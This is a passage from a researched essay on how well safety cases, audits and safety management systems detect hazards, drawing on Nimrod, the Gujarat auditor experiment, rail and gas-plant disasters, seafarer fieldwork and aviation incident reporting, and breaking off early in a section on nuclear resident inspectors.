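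Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official review. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and that another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. About 40 per cent of the hazards in BAE's analysis were still marked as open when the company presented its work as complete.

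He thought the main reason was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than they supposed. A fleet that suffers a fatal fire once every 30 years on average has a more than one in three chance of going 30 years without one. The aircraft was also lost shortly after air-to-air refuelling, which the RAF had added in the 1980s, so the earliest years of the record gave no evidence about the dangers of refuelling in flight.

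The most serious criticism of safety cases in general is that people who have to argue that something is safe will look for evidence that it is. If they already believe the conclusion, they will see unexamined hazards as paperwork to finish later. In a speech to the oil industry, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), Haddon-Cave said that outsourcing the safety case had produced a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe when it clearly was not.

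He still wanted to keep safety cases. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary, he proposed that the organisation that runs the aircraft should write the case itself, keep it short and in proportion to the risk, and call it a "risk case", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014) by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), a single regulator for military airworthiness that the government set up in April 2010 on his advice. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* later reviewed the regulator's progress on each recommendation.

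Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod had a safety case document but not the rest of the system. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in 2012 that a safety case regime also needs a competent, independent regulator and the involvement of the workforce. An offshore operator has to convince an authority that can keep its platform shut, whereas BAE had to convince a customer that was coping with reorganisation and budget cuts and already believed the aircraft was safe.

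The reply is fair, and the creation of the MAA suggests that the government agreed with it. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser and was still lost. An outside regulator can also come to believe that an old platform is safe anyway, particularly if it has accepted the case before. Writing the case in-house has the same weakness, because the people who maintain an aircraft know where the hot pipes are but, after 30 years, may be the least likely to worry about them.

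## How much can an audit see?

An outside auditor has not spent 30 years getting used to an old aircraft, but usually has only a few days to look at it. The auditor examines a small part of the work and draws conclusions about the rest. As with a measuring instrument, it is possible to estimate how often an audit will miss something.

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the likelihood that the auditor discovers a breach and then reports it. Sharma found almost no theory about safety audits, and so applied DeAngelo's definition to shipping in *Development Of Model for Measuring Audit Quality in Maritime Safety Management*. An auditor must both discover and report a breach, so one who notices 60 per cent of the problems and reports half of those records only 30 per cent. Noticing problems depends mainly on skill and effort, and reporting them depends mainly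 on independence.

### Twenty records from a large file

Suppose a ferry sails four times a day, so its officers should file about 1,460 bow-door reports a year, but nobody made the report on 5 per cent of departures, or 73 of them. If an auditor draws 20 departures at random, each has a 95 per cent chance of having a report, so the chance that all 20 have one is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of the records reveals a breach and the auditor draws *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

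| Share of records that reveal a breach | Chance that 20 random records show none | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 119 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |

(The formula assumes that the file is much larger than the sample. In a small file, the auditor would need somewhat fewer records than the last column shows.)

A sample of 20 departures will therefore usually reveal a common lapse but miss a rare one. That is acceptable if the lapse is a missing signature, but failing to check the doors is more serious. A crew that does so on one departure in 200 will do it about seven times a year, and nine times out of ten the auditor's sample will include none of those departures.

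A clean result should also reassure the regulator less than one might expect. Suppose the regulator thinks a company is equally likely to have no breaches or to have them in 5 per cent of its records. If 20 random records are clean, the chance that the company has breaches falls from 50 per cent to 26 per cent. If the second possibility is instead breaches in 0.5 per cent of records, the chance falls only to 47 per cent, so the regulator has learned almost nothing. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. They find it both in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work.

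### What the company can do to the sample

In the formula, *p* is the share of breaches among the records the auditor can draw, and the company has some control over it. If the company knows the audit date, its staff can go through the file beforehand. If they fill in half of the missing reports, *p* falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent and the chance of a clean sample rises from 36 to 60 per cent.

If a manager chooses which files to bring out, the effect may be larger. Suppose he leaves out most of the bad weeks and *p* falls to 0.5 per cent. The auditor would then have to read about 205 of his records to have the same chance of finding a breach as with 20 she picked at random, and picking them herself takes almost no extra effort.

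This can happen even when the company is honest. A manager who expects visitors will naturally put his best crew on duty. Auditors can also bias the sample themselves, as the Federal Aviation Administration's inspectors did by visiting Boeing mostly on weekday first shifts. If breaches happen only at night, *p* is zero for an auditor who samples only during the day.

Some breaches leave a clean record, for example when an officer signs for doors he has not checked. Reading more log entries will not reveal these breaches. The auditor has to watch departures, or compare the log with something the officer did not write, such as camera footage.

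These effects compound. Suppose the crew breaks the door procedure on 5 per cent of departures, half of these breaches leave a clean record, and staff correct half of the remaining records before the auditor's visit. Breaches are then visible in only 1.25 per cent of the records, and a sample of 20 will miss them all 78 per cent of the time. If the auditor also hesitates to annoy a client and reports what she finds only half the time, the chance that the regulator hears about the problem is 11 per cent. It would have been 64 per cent if the records had shown every breach and the auditor had reported everything she found. The percentages are invented, but none of them seems extreme.

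### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers can rarely measure how much auditors leave out, because nobody knows the true number of breaches. Pollution is an exception, since a second person can measure the same chimney or drain again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, that used such repeat measurements.

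Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, took measurements and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to audit. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

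The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. Under the new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
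- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is dust and soot in the air. The back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Honest readings taken ten days apart would also differ, but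 in both directions, and they would not cluster just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as being within the limit.

The new arrangement reduced these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some remained, as auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, while back-checks found only 14 per cent there. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time also reported fewer passes under the new one, so the improvement cannot be due only to more honest firms joining the experiment.

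Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contribute a good deal to the result, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

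The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions and most of them were still over the limit afterwards. These plants probably cut the most because an accurate report exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity, compared with under 10 per cent for plants just over the limit.

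The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They add that two years may be too short to see whether auditors and back-checkers would start to collude. About 30 per cent of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a given year, and more honest auditors could not help with those plants.

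The main difficulty in applying the experiment to safety management is that a pollution reading is a number that can be compared with a legal limit. If two auditors disagree about whether a ferry company's managers listen to their captains, no instrument can settle the disagreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors whom companies choose and pay will report falsely when they can, but somewhat weaker evidence that the same remedy would work for a safety management system.

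### Which auditors report more

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill used nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies to study the auditors themselves. The auditors checked conditions such as working hours, child labour and safety. They reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

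These auditors were not assigned at random, so there may be other explanations. For example, a buyer that already distrusts a factory may pay for the audit itself and send its best team. There were also no back-checks, so a longer list of violations may not be more accurate. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where auditors were assigned at random and the researchers knew what the auditors should have found.

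The finding about repeat visits is less obvious, since an auditor who knows a factory ought to know where to look. Auditors may become friendly with the people they audit, or stop noticing what they have seen before. The usual remedy is regular rotation, but Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years at a plant and still had widespread false reporting. A new auditor who wants the plant's business next year has the same reason to be lenient as the previous one.

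Differences in skill and leniency may both contribute to the fivefold spread in findings between shipping's auditing bodies. Nobody can tell how much each contributes without repeat audits of the same ships.

### Three companies with safety systems on paper

For *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae collected investigators' statements about what auditors could have done from 44 reports on major accidents. They identified nine kinds of failure, including misjudging how serious a threat was, not pressing for action as a known problem got worse, being unsure what the audit was for, and examining paperwork instead of critical hazards. Some auditors missed the threat while praising the company, which Hutchinson and his co-authors call "failing silently". Because every company in the sample had an accident, the study cannot show how often audits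 fail in general.

The explosion at the Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia, is a case of silent failure. It killed two workers on 25 September 1998 and cut off most of the state's gas supply for about two weeks. Pumps that circulated warm oil had stopped, and a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle. When operators let hot oil back in, the exchanger broke and released flammable vapour. The operators had no training or procedure for this situation.

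Esso, which ran the plant, had planned a hazard and operability study of this older section but never carried it out. About six months before the explosion, auditors reported that employees understood the company's safety management system and used it widely. Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who defended safety cases after Nimrod, argued in *Lessons from Longford* (2000) that an audit has to be good enough to find bad news and get it to the top of the company. The directors got good news from this audit, although people in the company knew that the study had not been done.

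A larger sample would not have helped at Longford, because the study, like the removal record for Boeing's door plug, did not exist. To notice the gap, an auditor would have had to start from a list of the plant's sections and ask for the study of each one.

Metro-North, a commuter railway serving New York, had a written safety programme that had little to do with the work. Five accidents on the railway between May 2013 and March 2014 killed six people and injured 126. *Performance Based Regulation and Detecting the Pathogens*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the National Transportation Safety Board's findings that the programme had existed for many years but was "little more than a paperwork exercise", and that few employees knew about it.

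The federal railway regulator had proposed in 2012 to make such programmes compulsory, expecting that most railways would only have to identify and describe procedures they should already have. An auditor who checked whether Metro-North had a programme would have found one. Asking even a few employees about it would have been far more useful. If nine in ten employees had never heard of the programme, an auditor who asked just two at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one who hadn't.

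The deadliest of the five accidents would have been harder for an auditor to anticipate. On 1 December 2013 a driver with undiagnosed sleep apnoea, a disorder that prevents restful sleep, dozed off and entered a 30 mph curve at 82 mph, and four people died. Neither the regulator nor the railway required screening for the disorder, so an auditor checking the railway against its obligations would have had no non-conformity to record.

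In the Lac-Mégantic case, the regulator's auditors did find serious problems. On 6 July 2013, an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. The driver had parked it on a slope and set too few hand brakes. Firefighters later shut down the locomotive because of an engine fire, and air slowly leaked from the air brakes that had been helping to hold the train.

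The Transportation Safety Board of Canada investigated the regulator, Transport Canada, as well as the railway, Montreal, Maine & Atlantic. According to the passages that Aerossurance quotes, Transport Canada reviewed the railway's safety management system in 2003 and found that it complied with the regulations. The regulator's staff noticed at the time that the railway was weak at assessing risks and had no procedure for internal audits. They did not audit the system's effectiveness until 2010, although inspections had already shown clearly that it was not working.

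In 2010 the inspectors learned that the railway had not put any of its system into effect. The railway said it was waiting for approval from the regulator, Transport Canada, and the inspectors explained that Transport Canada does not approve these systems. They again found no internal audit procedure. A 2012 audit covered only a small part of the system. By the time of the accident the railway had never audited itself, and Transport Canada had no procedure for checking whether the railway had carried out its corrective actions.

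An inspector might have found it easier to check how the railway parked its trains than to assess its management system. Two days after the disaster, investigators found another of its oil trains improperly secured. Two trains are not a random sample, but they suggest that an inspector who tested the hand brakes on a few parked trains could have found the problem years earlier. Wendy Tadros, who chaired the safety board, said federal auditors had not been "pulling back the curtains" to see what was happening inside the company.

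### What companies do about the findings

DeAngelo's definition doesn't cover what happens after an auditor reports a breach. The Canadian auditors reported the missing internal audits in 2003 and 2010, and nothing changed. Whether a report leads to change depends on the corrective action. In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions from safety audits. An episode of The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, summarises the result as a weak connection between audits and physical safety improvements. Hutchinson said in the episode that some audits were very poorly suited to finding out about day-to-day work and its risks.

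Correcting a document can be important. On Piper Alpha, the paper permits should have kept the operators from starting the pump. A useful test of a correction is whether anyone will do the job differently because of it.

Companies sometimes fail to provide even physical equipment that an auditor has asked for. A New Jersey Transit train crash in September 2016 killed one person and injured 114. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* reports that federal auditors had earlier asked for emergency tools on board and working fire extinguishers, and that neither was available when the train crashed. This equipment is about as easy to buy and check as anything an auditor could ask for, though it could not have prevented the crash.

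### The case that audits do improve systems

Most of this evidence comes from accidents or from a market in which auditors were faking their readings, so it may make audits look less effective than they are. Audits could still gradually improve companies in ways that accident reports would not show. *A study on the effectiveness of the ISM Code* (Lee, 2016), a master's dissertation at the World Maritime University, looked for this effect in shipping. It compared ships' safety audits with the port state control inspections that followed them, and inspections with the audits that followed, using intervals of 180 and 365 days. If audits work, a ship should do better at its next inspection.

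Audits improved the safety management system overall, but the effect appeared only after the longer interval. Port inspections worked faster but in fewer areas, such as maintenance and documentation, where audits had a weak effect. This difference in speed is plausible because a crew can replace a leaking hose before the ship sails, but a company may need months to change how its office plans repairs.

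The evidence is fairly weak, however. Every ship under the Code must be audited, so there is no unaudited group for comparison. A ship with an unusually bad result will also tend to do better next time whatever its owner does, because bad luck usually contributes to a very bad result. Lee concluded that the Code was only partly working, and wanted auditors to pay more attention to whether companies had corrected the faults that port inspectors found.

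The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that audits can change what companies do, because plants were randomly assigned to the new arrangement and those that got it cut their pollution. But the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and often did. When asked on the podcast whether audits improve the safety of work, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

### Changes that raise detection

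The best-supported change is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, and to have someone else repeat part of the auditors' work (back-checks). Duflo and colleagues tested these measures as a package, so their experiment does not show how much each one contributed. They argue that the measures depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If companies still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks.

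There is some separate evidence for two parts of the new arrangement, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. It did not jump at the other plants. The bonus is the most likely explanation, though something else might have changed at the same time. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. When the colleges began checking plants under the old arrangement, auditors whose client had just been checked reported more accurately at other plants under that arrangement.

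A regulator could check its safety audits by sending a second auditor to a random selection of companies without showing her the first auditor's reports. Large differences between the two auditors' reports would reveal careless or lenient auditors. Agreement would be less informative, because two auditors with the same training and checklist may overlook the same hazard.

The arithmetic suggests that auditors find more problems when they visit unannounced and pick their own samples, but there is not as much direct evidence for this. Gujarat's back-checkers came without warning and found far more pollution than the ordinary auditors, who made appointments. But the back-checkers also had different employers and incentives, so the surprise may have contributed little. It is still hard to think of a good reason to let a company choose which records the auditor sees, whereas an unannounced visit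 can waste the auditor's time if the ship is at sea or the people who can answer questions are away.

The supply-chain study supports better training, more experienced teams and auditors who are new to the site, though it was not an experiment. These matter most for hazards like the one at Longford, where an auditor can notice a missing study only if she knows which studies a gas plant should have.

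The case for combining audits with inspections rests on accidents and on Lee's comparison. After the crash of a DC-3 airliner, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada warned, in a passage that Aerossurance quotes, that regulators who check safety processes but hardly check compliance with the rules may leave unsafe practices in place. An inspector can test the hand brakes on a parked train regardless of what is in the railway's manual. Such a test would probably have been more useful at Lac-Mégantic than another audit of the documents, because Transport Canada already knew that the railway was not using the system it had on paper.

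## Why does the written system drift away from the work?

The railway in the Lac-Mégantic disaster had a written safety management system but had not put it into practice. Auditors can discover that fairly easily. They have more trouble with a company whose employees fill in every form but do the work their own way, because an auditor who spends two days on a ship mostly sees the forms. The best evidence about such companies comes from researchers who sailed with the crews.

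When the International Maritime Organization surveyed people in shipping in 2004 and 2005, at least 96 per cent of the 3,109 respondents called the ISM Code useful. *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (Bhattacharya, 2012) recounts that the experts in charge rejected the result because they thought the sample was biased in the Code's favour. They recommended fieldwork, which Bhattacharya did himself.

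### Two accounts of the same ships

Between 2006 and 2009, Bhattacharya studied two tanker companies with offices in Europe. He interviewed 20 managers and 67 seafarers, read the companies' manuals and correspondence, and spent 49 days on four ships, keeping a diary of what people did. Both companies had good reputations, and port inspectors detained their ships less often than average, so they were not among the industry's worst operators.

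The managers said that their safety system was sound and that accidents happened when seafarers ignored it. The managers could not see what went on at sea, and crews changed every few months, so they considered strict standard procedures essential. The seafarers said that their own experience kept the ship safe. One chief officer complained that the manual listed the checks to make before cleaning a tank, which everyone knew, but had no instructions for when something went wrong. On one ship the engineers relied on a manual they had compiled themselves, with diagrams of the pipes and notes on problems from earlier jobs.

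On all four ships, officers spent several hours a week on forms and checklists, sometimes while they were supposed to be keeping watch. They completed some forms long after the event and made up others. Bhattacharya saw a second officer on watch filling in the planning forms for a voyage that was already over.

*The Legitimacy of Safety Management Systems in the Minds of Norwegian Seafarers* (Vandeskog, 2015) describes similar behaviour. Vandeskog, an anthropologist, spent three to eight days on each of eight ships between 2012 and 2014, mostly off Norway. He wanted to learn about life at sea in general, but the crews kept complaining about safety paperwork. One captain described a port where the sailing is so difficult and the paperwork so heavy that no master can get the required rest. Every master still ticks "yes" to the question on the last departure checklist about whether he has slept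 enough. Another officer had to turn on a light to complete a night-sailing checklist, which included a question about whether his eyes had adjusted to the dark, and the light ruined his night vision.

Vandeskog acknowledges that his sample was not representative, and people who dislike paperwork may underestimate how much it helps them. He also thinks formal safety systems have probably prevented many injuries. The false entries are stronger evidence than the complaints, because an officer who invents an entry has not used the form to make the ship safer.

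### Procedures for someone other than the user

The ISM Code leaves companies free to write short, practical manuals, yet they write long ones. In *How deregulation can become overregulation*, Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues (2020) asked 35 employees of Norwegian fish farms and 10 officers on coastal cargo ships why this happens.

Many small shipping companies buy a ready-made system from a consultant because it is likely to pass an audit. Some of these systems were designed for large offshore vessels with more complicated work. One officer recalled throwing away a few simple sheets and getting 23 binders in their place. His crew later cut them down, but others said a new system often arrived before they had time to adapt the old one.

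Managers also worry about who will be blamed for an accident. A manager at a fish farm said the company needed a procedure for every task, because if something went wrong without one, "one gets hung". A worker there mentioned a procedure stating that forklift drivers need a licence. He already knew that, but the procedure lets the company show after an accident that it told him. Another manager, responsible for the safety system, did not expect employees to use the procedures actively.

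This study included only what people said about excessive rules, so it probably makes the problem look worse than it is. One fish farm company had a simple system that its employees liked, which suggests the long manuals are avoidable.

*One size fits all?* (2016), an earlier Norwegian study, traced how general goals turn into detailed paperwork. The researchers interviewed 19 officials, 12 office staff at companies that run fast passenger boats, and 16 crew members. The officials said that during an audit they had to check whether a company had a system and followed it, but not how good the system was. British auditors are supposed to judge that too. A company can satisfy such a check with written instructions, which cost much less than another crew member or better equipment.

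In one company, the Code's general duty to ensure safe operation had become a set course for each route, regardless of wind and current. Experienced navigators broke the procedure when they adjusted the course to the conditions. Officials also described software that let a company reprint last year's risk assessment without anyone thinking about the risks.

### Why the paperwork grows

After an accident or an audit finding, a company has to show that it has acted. A new procedure is quick and cheap to write, and the auditor can easily see it at the next visit. The people Størkersen and her colleagues interviewed said that companies commonly close a finding by writing a new procedure.

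Removing a procedure is harder than adding one. A manager who deletes one will look careless if an accident follows, while the crew does the extra work if it stays. Suppose a ferry company has five findings a year and adds a one-minute check before departure for each. After six years, the officer has half an hour of extra checks to fit into the same stop. He will probably sign for some he has not done, and the log does not distinguish the bow door check from trivial ones. In 2018, the safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to accumulated safety work that does not make operations safer.

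Seafarers can be wrong about which paperwork is clutter. One officer resented a non-conformity for failing to plan each voyage, because he saw his voyages as all the same. But weather and traffic vary on the same route, so the auditor's finding may have been reasonable.

In *Bureaucracy overload calling for audit implosion*, a thesis based on 83 interviews, Størkersen (2018) argues that the Code's requirements for documentation and verification have overwhelmed its main purpose. Managers behave as if they had less freedom than the Code gives them. She wants safety measures to depend much less on whether an auditor can check them. That would probably help a good company, but it would also make it easier for a bad one to hide that it does nothing about safety.

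### Fear of reporting

A company can correct a bad procedure only if employees tell it that the procedure doesn't work. Fear of blame was the most common finding on all four tankers that Bhattacharya studied. Both companies promised in writing not to blame people who reported incidents. Yet their forms asked whether the crew had ignored regulations, and the suggested root causes included "lack of ability". A chief officer said that his ship reported only damage and injuries, because anything else would give the office ammunition against the crew.

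The ratings, seafarers below the rank of officer, had even more reason to keep quiet. They worked on short contracts and worried that a remark in an appraisal would keep them from getting the next contract, so they said little at safety meetings. One manager who visited the ships wondered whether they were silent because they spoke poor English, lacked training or had no motivation.

Bhattacharya considers insecure employment the main underlying cause. He cites a review of 48 studies, 44 of which linked job insecurity to poor communication with managers. But his own study had no company with permanent crews for comparison. Employees also feared retaliation at Boeing, where unions are strong, so a secure contract probably helps but may not be enough.

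Reporting can also be a nuisance. A captain told Vandeskog that after he reported a sailor's cut finger, he had to write several more reports and attend meetings at the office in his time off, without pay. When the cook on his ship slightly burned her hand, neither of them was sure whether to report it.

Targets of zero make this worse. If a company aims for no injuries and no non-conformities, every honest report counts against somebody, and a crew can meet the target by reporting nothing. Seafarers told Vandeskog that "zero injuries" goals were absurd. A cargo ship officer said that a ready-made system made it easy for the owner to get zero non-conformities, but that nobody then adapted the system to the ship. Fish farm employees prepared for whichever auditor was coming. One auditor had lived through a chemical accident and looked mainly at chemicals, while others might walk past a crane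 in terrible condition.

These interviews give plausible motives for hiding problems, but the researchers did not measure how many problems people hid. In any case, a low injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, as BP found at Texas City.

### Safety officers and the timetable

A company's safety staff should notice when the crew stops following a procedure, but they often work for the managers who would have to pay for a better one. In one of Bhattacharya's tanker companies, the two designated persons were also senior managers. A safety manager who also worked as an internal auditor said that checking documents was "the only thing I do". If he had looked further and found the procedures useless, he would have been criticising a system he was responsible for.

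In the Norwegian passenger companies, the safety department was often one person with a small budget. One of these employees had recently had to explain to an operations manager why safety work needed money at all. They could cite the Code as a legal requirement when asking for money, but they found it hard to get funding for anything beyond what it required. Internal checks can still be useful. A cargo ship's officer who thought his vessel was in good order said an internal auditor saw everything the crew had become blind to.

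Production pressure affects both safety staff and crews. Norwegian counties hire private companies to run passenger boats and must choose the cheapest bid if other things are equal. Most counties also fine the company whenever a boat misses its schedule. *One size fits all?* reports that one navigator agreed with a procedure telling him to concentrate entirely on navigation and stay off the telephone in difficult waters. But navigators said they constantly got calls from customers, the office and the next crew, and had to find replacements for sick colleagues. These distractions usually don't cause an accident, while a late boat costs the company money the same day.

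The ferry company in the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster had given its officers similarly conflicting orders. According to Mr Justice Sheen's report, the officer in charge of loading was supposed to make sure the bow doors were secure, but another order could require him to be on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing. He could not reliably follow both orders. A manager at Zeebrugge had also written a memo urging staff to get fully loaded ships away 15 minutes early.

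The crews did not resent all procedures. Most crew members in the passenger study valued mandatory rest periods, protective equipment, emergency training and electronic maintenance records. One man who had worked in the job for 17 years remembered having no emergency training when he started. Procedures seem to work best when the crew has time to follow them and can see what they are for.

### Four theories of the gap

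Sociologists have several explanations for the gap between the written system and the work, and they disagree about who knows that it exists.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan described **decoupling** in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). An organisation adopts formal structures because the law, customers or the public expect them. If the structures get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them on paper, works differently in practice, and avoids checking closely whether the two match. For example, a ferry officer signs that the bow doors are shut without looking at them, and the office accepts his signature. Everyone involved may be partly aware of this, but the arrangement suits them until a ship sails with its doors open.

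Michael Power, an accounting scholar, put more of the blame on auditing itself in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor can rarely observe all the work, so the company creates records and control systems for the auditor to examine instead. When something goes wrong, people demand more audits. Power agreed that the records might be decoupled from the work, but also warned that auditing could "colonise" an organisation, changing what people do and value.

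Vandeskog saw an example of this on a ship leaving harbour in thick fog. The officer remembered that the client required a risk assessment meeting in such conditions and gathered the bridge crew at the back of the wheelhouse. For ten minutes nobody kept a lookout or sounded the horn. The ship would have been safer if he had invented the record of the meeting, as officers on other ships did with their checklists.

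Diane Vaughan's **normalisation of deviance** describes how people take a growing risk without realising it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the American space shuttle that broke up in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had first damaged a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets in 1981, although the design did not allow for any damage. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that a safety margin remained and accepted the damage. As later flights came back with more, they widened the range they considered acceptable. They discussed the damage in formal reviews and recorded it. A seal failed completely during the 1986 launch, which took place on an unusually cold morning.

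This differs from decoupling because the written system changes along with the practice. Suppose a ferry crew starts saving time by closing the bow doors after leaving the berth. If the crew conceals this, an auditor can detect it by comparing the log with the departures. If the managers review the practice after 200 safe trips and change the procedure to allow it, the auditor will find the crew following the manual. Only someone who judges the practice by an outside standard, such as how much water the ship could take on, is likely to object.

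In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Rae and Provan offer a distinction more than a theory of how drift begins. **Safety work** is what people do in the name of safety, such as audits, risk assessments and meetings. The **safety of work** means that people do not get hurt. Signing the door log is safety work even if water can still enter the ship. Safety work also satisfies regulators and shows employees that managers care, so a company has reasons to continue it even if it prevents no accidents. Rae and Provan claim that the effect of such activities on accidents needs its own evidence, not that the activities are useless.

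The fieldwork on ships fits decoupling best, since the crews generally knew the forms were false. But a researcher who spends a few days on board will notice a false form much more easily than a standard that has slipped over ten years, so the studies may miss much of what Vaughan described. The theories also suggest different remedies. Watching the work can expose decoupling, but a company that has normalised a danger needs an outsider who knows the hazard. If Power is right, adding more records to catch either problem could make matters worse.

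### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

American aviation has a way to learn about many errors that do not appear in a company's records. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

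The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, the space agency, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It has no power to punish pilots. A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened. The form has a separate strip for the person's name and contact details.
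2. Experienced analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the people who can correct it.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter with a date stamp and does not keep the name.
4. The analysts remove other identifying details and put the report in a database that anyone can search.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the reporter can use the strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence.

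This protection applies only if the reporter sends the form within ten days and the violation was unintentional. It does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. These limits address the objection that a non-punitive scheme lets reckless people escape punishment. They also mean that someone who knowingly broke a rule under pressure from a manager may get no protection.

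Many airlines run a second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, which deals with individual cases. Employees' reports go to a committee with one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA, who must agree on what to do. They may ask for more training or propose a change to a procedure. The airline and the FAA agree not to punish employees for reports the committee accepts, but the committee excludes those involving intentional violations, crimes, or drug or alcohol use. The scheme depends on trust among all three parties. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 when the company and the union could not agree on protection from discipline.

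Many people evidently trust NASA's system, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but this does not prove that it prevents accidents. NASA does not verify most reports, and people choose what to send, so nobody can calculate error rates from them. Pilots also have a particular reason to report violations that they think the FAA has already noticed.

Shipping could copy parts of these schemes, and Britain has had a confidential programme for seafarers, CHIRP Maritime, since 2003. But NASA's system mainly protects pilots from the regulator, whereas the seafarers on Bhattacharya's tankers were afraid of their employer. A company can decline to rehire a rating who complains, without ever punishing him. He is also easier to identify than an airline pilot, because a report about a jammed door on a particular ferry could have come from only a few people. An agreement like the airlines' would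 suit ratings better, but it needs a union strong enough to negotiate it, and Bhattacharya found almost no union support on board.

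## Do resident inspectors and peer review work better in nuclear power?

The regulator's inspectors work at American nuclear plants every day, unlike a ship's auditors, and the industry separately sends experienced people from other plants to look for problems. Both arrangements took shape after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and part of a reactor core melted.

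### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had begun stationing inspectors at some plants before the accident, and afterwards it put them at every plant. Each plant now has at least two. These resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, and read the reports that employees file when they find a fault. Employees at a typical plant file thousands of these a year, so the inspectors must choose which ones to pursue. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit to examine particular subjects, such as radiation protection.

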